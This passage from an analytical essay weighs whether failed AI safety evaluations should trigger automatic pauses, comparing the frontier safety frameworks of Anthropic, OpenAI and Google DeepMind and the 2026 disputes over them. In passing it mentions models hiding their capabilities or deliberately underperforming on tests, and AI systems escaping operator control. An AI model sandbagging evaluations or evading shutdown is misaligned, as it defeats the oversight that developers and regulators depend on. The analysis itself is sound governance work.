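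The model also shows how much risk firms might accept if they care only about their own profits. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and let *α* − *β* be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If both firms start at the safety line, they do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when the effective rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If profits grow by 10% a year and safety moves at half the top speed, the cutoff is 5% a year. Below that, both firms would profit more by racing, however much a disaster harmed everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of that harm.

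Fixed consequences also help engineers and regulators who want to stop a release. Under a discretionary policy, they must win an argument, often against more senior people and close to a launch. A fixed rule only requires them to show that the result meets the trigger.

The public can also check a fixed rule more easily. If a developer publishes its trigger and its test results, outsiders can see whether it stopped when it said it would, whereas they can rarely tell whether managers used discretion honestly. This check works less well for models that a company uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

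Committing early could still do harm if safety methods turn out differently than expected. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulated fixing a lab's division of computing power before anyone knew how well safety technology would work. The simulations showed little disadvantage to doing so, except where safety work also advanced capability. The result supports fixed budgets more directly than fixed pauses, because the model contains no failed tests.

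### When a failed evaluation comes too late

A failed evaluation can stop a release in time only if the failure comes before the model is dangerous. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to a related plan. Under that plan, developers would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe and halt development if they fail. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. The objection also applies to pauses triggered by failed evaluations.

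Once a developer has a dangerous model to test, someone could steal it. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra after testing it. Thieves could also take the methods for building such a model before the developer had finished it. A pause at one company would not stop others from finding more efficient methods and reaching the same ability. A model might also hide what it can do, as Astra could when testers told it to.

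The usual reply is to set the trigger early, so that protections become compulsory when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Karnofsky calls this a "buffer" in the Carnegie Endowment primer. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs one month to install protections. A model could cross the trigger the day after a test, and four months might then pass before the protections were ready, so the buffer must cover at least four months of progress.

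It is hard to know how much progress that will be. AI models already help with AI research, so a buffer that is wide enough this year may be too narrow next year. Developers can reduce the problem by testing more often and by continuing to monitor their strongest models during a pause. They can also widen the buffer, though this would cause more false alarms. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a coordinated pause is so intrusive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss a dangerous model, and they did not settle how to balance the two.

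A buffer answers the objection if abilities grow steadily and the tests can measure them. It helps much less if abilities jump suddenly or a model deliberately underperforms on the tests. Someone who takes those possibilities seriously will want a very wide buffer, and today's models may already fall inside it.

### Pausing without waiting for a trigger

The AI Futures Project's writers think it is time to stop. Westover argues that the break-in at Hugging Face and recent security failures at AI companies already show that full-speed development is unsafe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development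 as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic pause could only be a first step.

Westover adds that a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, while a company that stops now shows it is sincere by accepting the losses. A pause with no set date might also surprise governments and leave them too little time to reach an international agreement. If a bad result can halt development, companies have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one.

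These writers have also proposed measures that don't depend on a failed test. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how the companies use it. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable.

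Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Westover finds promises of this kind hard to believe. Amodei supports a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, whereas Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If those estimates are roughly right, a modest rule that applies to every new model achieves far more than a single pause.

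Much of the disagreement is about how much would be lost by stopping unnecessarily. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation, and thinks a society that stopped AI development would probably restart it before very long. Anyone who agrees has little reason to wait for a failed evaluation. Many people disagree, but they could still sign an if-then commitment, because it doesn't require them to accept that the danger is already here, as a pause now would.

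Conditions do not always make a pause easier to agree on, though. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that if a pause depends on what rivals do, a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely like doing. Irving prefers that one company pause first, on its own terms, and resume training if the others do not follow. A capability test gives clearer evidence than a guess about competitors' intentions, but a borderline result would raise the same difficulty.

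### What the proposals take from Wein's list

The strictest version of coordinated pausing, in which the law requires it, has more of Wein's features than an if-then commitment.

| Wein's feature | Coordinated pausing required by law | Karnofsky's if-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Required: an outside auditor tests every frontier model | Left open while commitments are voluntary |
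| No prosecutorial discretion | Required: every failure leads to a pause and an investigation | Left open |
| Strict construction | Rejected: the trigger should be read restrictively | Left open, though a buffer favours early action |
| Strict liability | Implied: the scheme lists no excuses | Optional: an "escape clause" may allow an excuse |
| Mandatory punishment | Required, but with no minimum length | Required only if protections are not ready |
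| Harsh penalty | Yes: training, deployment and related publication stop | Varies from no delay to not even storing the model |

Alaga and Schuett depart from Wein's list most clearly on strict construction. They want a narrow reading of "sufficiently dangerous" so that only rare cases set off a pause. They go further than Wein on liability, because coordinated pausing also burdens developers whose models have not failed.

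Karnofsky's escape clause would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. This is an excuse in Wein's sense, and it weakens the promise when competition is fiercest. Karnofsky accepts this for early, voluntary commitments because otherwise careful companies might fall behind careless ones.

A retroactive commitment would come closer to strict construction, since its supporters want companies to treat doubtful cases as failures. It would also impose a heavy minimum consequence, a pause that lasts until researchers agree on protections. An immediate pause or a cap on computing power fits Wein's list much less well, because neither responds to a violation. Westover's ideal is a competent organisation that continually judges how much AI research, and what kind, is good to do, rather than a fixed rule. Westover favours cruder limits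 only because nobody could agree on that arrangement or write it into law.

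## The case for deciding after the result is known

Westover's ideal organisation would not need a fixed rule, because it would judge each case well. Supporters of discretion claim only that people deciding after a test usually know more than the people who wrote the rule, including what the model did, which safeguards are ready and what competing models can already do. These supporters can agree that every failed evaluation deserves a serious response, as the University of Toronto does about cheating, and still object to choosing that response years ahead.

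### Not knowing what to write

For several years, Anthropic thought it was too early for detailed safety law. As Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), the company could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. This dilemma is at least as much a reason to act early as to wait.

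At the time, Anthropic supported transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence to write more precise rules later.

Amodei has since dropped his objection to passing binding law now. The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview helped convince him that the risks had arrived, and he now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release. But the government would have discretion over when to use that power, and he has not asked for an automatic rule. He still thinks it is too early to design the stricter measures that more dangerous models may need.

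In late 2024, a writer for Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that governments should make companies adopt if-then commitments and keep them, but should not yet put particular commitments into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger. The writer also thought it risky to wait for a model to cross a tripwire before starting on any law, since legislation might take another 24 months. The writer suggested asking people who say they are waiting for evidence what evidence would lead them to act, since someone who won't name any may simply oppose regulation.

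Others still make the argument from ignorance. An opinion piece in CyberScoop (2026) opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, partly because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has not finished its security standards for AI agents. The writer fears that compulsory shutdown controls would give attackers a new way in, but would support compulsory attack testing and stronger security requirements once the standards exist.

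Even simple-looking terms can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents they must report still have no settled definition. The Institute expects similar trouble with "critical safety incident" in AI rules, and "failed evaluation" would be no easier to define.

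### Painter on extreme security

METR, a research nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, has helped many companies write if-then commitments. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), describes where the drafting became difficult.

These commitments usually require stronger protection for a model's weights as the model becomes more capable. The security ranges from something like ordinary commercial practice to measures that should keep out criminal hackers and, at the highest levels, foreign states. A model that could automate AI research might need the highest level, because its developer could no longer be confident about what its AI systems couldn't do.

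It is unclear whether any company can provide that protection. Painter noted that experts disagree about how long a developer could hold out against a state trying to steal its models. A promise to reach state-proof security might therefore become a promise to stop indefinitely. Even lower levels of security can require more staff than a small company can spare. Someone told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean taking a startup's whole team of 30 off its research.

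The triggers were hard to write too. Companies wanted to know exactly which tests should represent each dangerous ability, and whether those tests measured any danger beyond what a person could already do with a Google search. Tests also became outdated quickly. METR built AI research tasks meant to take an expert eight hours, and models soon did about as well as human experts did in their first two hours. Once models can do the hardest available tasks, a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it fails them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is a later example. Painter suggested that future triggers might have to rely on incident reports or on how much a company uses AI in its own research, which would probably need more interpretation than a test score.

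Competition made things worse because a company might believe that dangerous models were already available elsewhere and that stopping would only increase the risk. The early proposals had an escape clause for this situation, similar to Karnofsky's, but they required the company to tell the authorities that the overall risk was now intolerable, press for state intervention and be open with its staff and the public. Nobody had settled what would count as pressing for intervention. Painter thought developers were very likely to feel pressure to cross their own lines because someone else had.

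These difficulties are only partly a reason to decide later. A test result can show what a model does but not whether a company can keep out foreign spies, so waiting for the result won't help the company answer that question. Painter wanted to make commitments more rigorous, and said that writing them had already led companies to hire more people for security and safety. Even an imprecise promise can lead to such hiring, but a plan to think about the problem later probably can't.

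### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice between rules and discretion, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge or official decides afterwards. An automatic pause is a rule, and OpenAI's commitment to keep risks "sufficiently minimized" is much closer to a standard.

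A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must decide the right answer in advance, but it takes less work to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing when many similar cases will arise. Suppose a rule takes 12 hours longer to write than a standard and saves one hour each time someone applies it. The time saved equals the extra writing time after 12 cases.

If the cases differ, the rule will sometimes require the wrong response. Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving per case, *p* the share of cases that the rule gets wrong and a standard would get right, and *m* the cost of each such mistake. Over *n* cases, the rule is worth having if *n*(*s* − *pm*) > *F*. Suppose *F* = 12, *s* = 1 and *m* = 3. If *p* is one fifth, the net saving is 0.4 per case, so the rule is worth having only if it covers more than 30 cases. If *p* is one third, the net saving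 is zero, so the rule is never worth having.

By this measure, rules look poorly suited to failed evaluations of frontier models. Only a few companies build such models, and the best-known problems of 2026, including Astra's cyber abilities, the Fable 5 jailbreak and the break-in at Hugging Face, had little in common. Their remedies differed just as widely. A legislator in 2024 could hardly have chosen the right remedy for each problem in advance.

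Counting only failures makes rules look worse than they are, however. Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer may plan for months around a model that never fails a test, and with a clear trigger it knows how much security to prepare. Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how complex it is. Legislators could write a rule with different responses for different failures, which would reduce mistakes but take more work to draft. If automatic monitoring raises many similar alarms during training, the same economics favours a fixed response, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for proving an alarm false.

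A more serious problem with using Kaplow's comparison to defend a developer's discretion is that it assumes everyone knows the costs of complying. A developer knows far more than a regulator about what a delay would cost and how well its safeguards work, and it can exaggerate both. Even an honest calculation may lead to the wrong decision. The developer in the earlier example released its model because others would bear most of the harm, and more information after the test would not have changed its choice. Kaplow's comparison is about the cost of reaching a decision, so it does not show that a developer with a stake in the answer will decide well.

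Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection against Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive is still a poor judge of whether the company should give up a large part of its income.

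### Amodei's case against a general pause

Stopping AI development harms other people as well as developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If that forecast is even roughly right, a long pause would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

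In his November essay, Amodei says he believes developers can build AI safely. His objection to a general pause depends mostly on this belief, though also on these benefits and the threat from authoritarian states. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers train, test and protect their models. If the careful developers stop, less careful ones will make those choices.

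Amodei also thinks a leading company can improve the others' behaviour. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes as thezvi, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that good work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company could set an example from second place, so the strategy does not clearly require Anthropic to lead.

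The worry about authoritarian states is a weaker objection to short pauses. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. If so, the lead is probably long enough for a pause of some weeks after a failed evaluation.

Pauses can also delay safety research. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He regards current models as a "gold mine" for research and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk, so his argument now supports slowing down. Lifland would want many years instead of one or two. A pause need not stop the research, however. OpenAI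 continued to test Astra while it stopped other internal work on the model.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost its belief in safe AI, but he named no test or threshold that would trigger the stop. Anthropic would also be the judge of its own beliefs, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken the promise.

Amodei argues mostly against stopping AI development in general. When a developer pauses one failed model, the public loses only what that model would have added to existing ones, and only until the pause ends. The losses he describes are a much stronger objection to coordinated pausing, where one company's failure could stop similar work everywhere.

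### Who decides, over what and on what grounds

A law that leaves the decision until later has to name someone to make it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that lawmakers want AI "kill switches" while it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Public support for drastic action is already considerable. In a poll the article cites, half of US adults said AI development should pause, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

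The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left most of this unsettled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It was unclear what the department could lawfully switch off. Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Controlling the weights would mainly have shut out the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. The department could perhaps control dangerous outputs, but its power to control all foreign access was more doubtful, because US export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over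 the internet.

The two sides also disagreed about the grounds for a shutdown. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models shared. There was no written standard for deciding which account justified a shutdown.

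Frazier's questions do not cover how anyone would carry out the decision. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that US officials could not lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They would probably need a court order and might struggle to find the right computers. Even after a cut, backup power could keep a data centre running, as it did in two recent events. This matters less for an ordinary failed evaluation, because the developer can still switch off its own model.

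### Developer, independent body or government

The developer usually has the best information and can act fastest. OpenAI, for example, could stop work on Astra without asking anyone. The argument from ignorance therefore supports a developer's discretion quite well, but the developer's stake in the decision counts heavily against that discretion. Painter especially wanted to prevent companies from pretending that they had managed a risk.

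An independent body can have much of the same information with less reason to favour release. Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents, to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But an evaluator without further powers can still be easy to ignore. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but does not let it block them. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer can release anyway, so the requirement depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. An evaluator that relies on a developer for income or continued access may also hesitate to give that developer bad news.

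A government can compel a developer to stop and take account of harm to people who are not the developer's customers. It may also have political reasons for acting. Before the Fable order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on how its models could be used. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government applied export controls selectively to a company it disliked, with no published criteria. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews and disclaimed compulsory licensing.

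A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that even if the government was right about the jailbreak, officials had no trusted, standard process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. This argument does not depend on the order having been retaliation. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

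The losses from stopping a model are a better reason to give discretion to a government than to a developer, because a developer feels its own lost sales much more than the harm to strangers. But a government that can stop any model without giving its reasons may impose those losses carelessly. An independent body with full access seems best placed to judge whether a model has failed and what would fix it, provided a government can enforce its findings under published criteria.

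A developer should still be free to stop sooner than anyone requires. Its interests mostly favor release, so there is much less reason to distrust its judgment when it pauses against those interests, as Anthropic did with pretraining.

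## What AI companies' own frameworks say will happen

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about the results. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework, and its leaders judge the results. The frameworks differ mainly in what leaders must do when a model crosses a threshold, and whether a competitor's behaviour can excuse them from doing it.

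### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments before loosening its rules.

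Anthropic's policy became less automatic in October 2024. Until then, signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter protections. Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that called only for more tests and faster preparation. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

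Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic had to promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, which did not always mean stopping. By then, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

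In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, Anthropic said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

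Some critics think if-then commitments were always the wrong strategy. They would rather have put the effort into laws that slow development directly, such as liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on new data centres. Defenders reply that campaigns for an immediate pause have achieved even less, and that the habit of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching protections has changed how companies behave. The defenders may be right about the politics, but Anthropic removed the duty to stop, and a company can test and protect its models without that duty.

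In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. Tom's Hardware, which reported the statement, thought this was obviously not going to happen. Yet in November Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks on its own, so its argument about competitors seems to apply mostly to long pauses.

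### When Anthropic must now delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires the company to delay development or deployment in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic's framework requires it to delay if it has built or will soon build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do so. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

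Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but does not necessarily promise to delay.

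These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it added wording in April clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It used that freedom in the six-week postponement.

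Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees and interprets the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They need approval from both only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

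The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. There were nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. An amendment can have much the same effect as a waiver. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found that it had missed its three-month deadline for a round of evaluations by only three days. It responded by relaxing the rule, extending the interval to six months for the plausible reason that teams should not rush their tests.

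### Two statements about one threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold.

Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic saw, or expected to see, AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

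Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two normal years therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) to reach that gain in one year, which is three normal years of progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3).

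Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research work it would take to triple progress in algorithms with the same computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power contribute about equally to this progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra estimates about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold.

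*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces several revisions to Anthropic's statements to investors. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already occurred and warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models and its general pace of progress rather than on its current models.

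Both November statements can be true because Anthropic needs only to expect the doubling. The system card covers one model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, though Anthropic called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 uncertain. The statement to investors covers the direction of the company's research as a whole.

Zinner sees a good reason to count expectations, because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time those scores show a faster trend. A company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

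### What METR found and could not publish

METR had been studying the same question inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there and finished on October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

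On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

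The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

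The main estimate is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side, so the published figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it had. Cotra had not seen METR's full report and based this judgment on the public version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence.

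The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform, which matter especially because Anthropic based its determination on expectations. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that conclusion on trust too. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

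An earlier disagreement shows how much such omissions can matter. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

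In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse (METR, 2026).

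On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR but would not hand over the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could share the report confidentially, and asked for a copy by December 11.

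### What the policy then required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company had planned several other measures for this point:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems
- test systematically whether its models behave as intended
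- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them
- publish risk reports on this work, with outside review.

These plans are much less demanding than Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a top-tier state or the company's own chief executive couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing such risks but does not guarantee that it will meet this standard.

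The determination may not even have made outside review compulsory. Anthropic must obtain a review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information important to the overall assessment. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic had based its determination on future models and placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, it could argue that it did not yet have a highly capable model. By the same argument, most of its duties to delay would not yet apply, although the duty that comes with a clear lead can begin when such a model is imminent.

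Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It had written the threshold itself and revised it in April and July, though a company can reasonably want time to think about a forecast. A more automatic policy would have specified at least the first step beforehand, such as a short hold on new training while an outside body checked the forecast.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

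The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework retains more of the original if-then promise. It still requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model or developing a Critical one. Until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, it must halt further development, as it partly did with Astra.

The chief executive, or a person they choose, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders can act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who decide whether a model has met the standard can also change it.

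OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders can check the announcement, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions.

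Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below those levels, which work like Karnofsky's buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The framework does not specify what the plan must contain.

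If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before the model's general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also requires this review for large-scale internal use. This matters because a model can speed up research without being released to customers.

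Google treats some protections, especially security measures, as recommendations for the whole industry because they do little for society unless other developers adopt them too. Anthropic made a similar argument for its 2026 rewrite. Google also expects to revise its framework as it learns more, and it can do so without any outside body's consent.

### The three frameworks on Wein's six features

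In this scoring, a model fails its evaluation if it crosses a capability threshold before the developer has adequate safeguards. The scores apply to version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework and the 2025 editions of the other two. OpenAI's framework comes closest to zero tolerance because missing safeguards can stop both release and development, but the company's leaders still decide which safeguards are sufficient.

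| Wein's feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Partly met: risk reports cover all public models but only some internal ones | Partly met: tests cover major new models, but only for a few kinds of danger | Partly met: tests cover the most advanced models, at intervals Google chooses |
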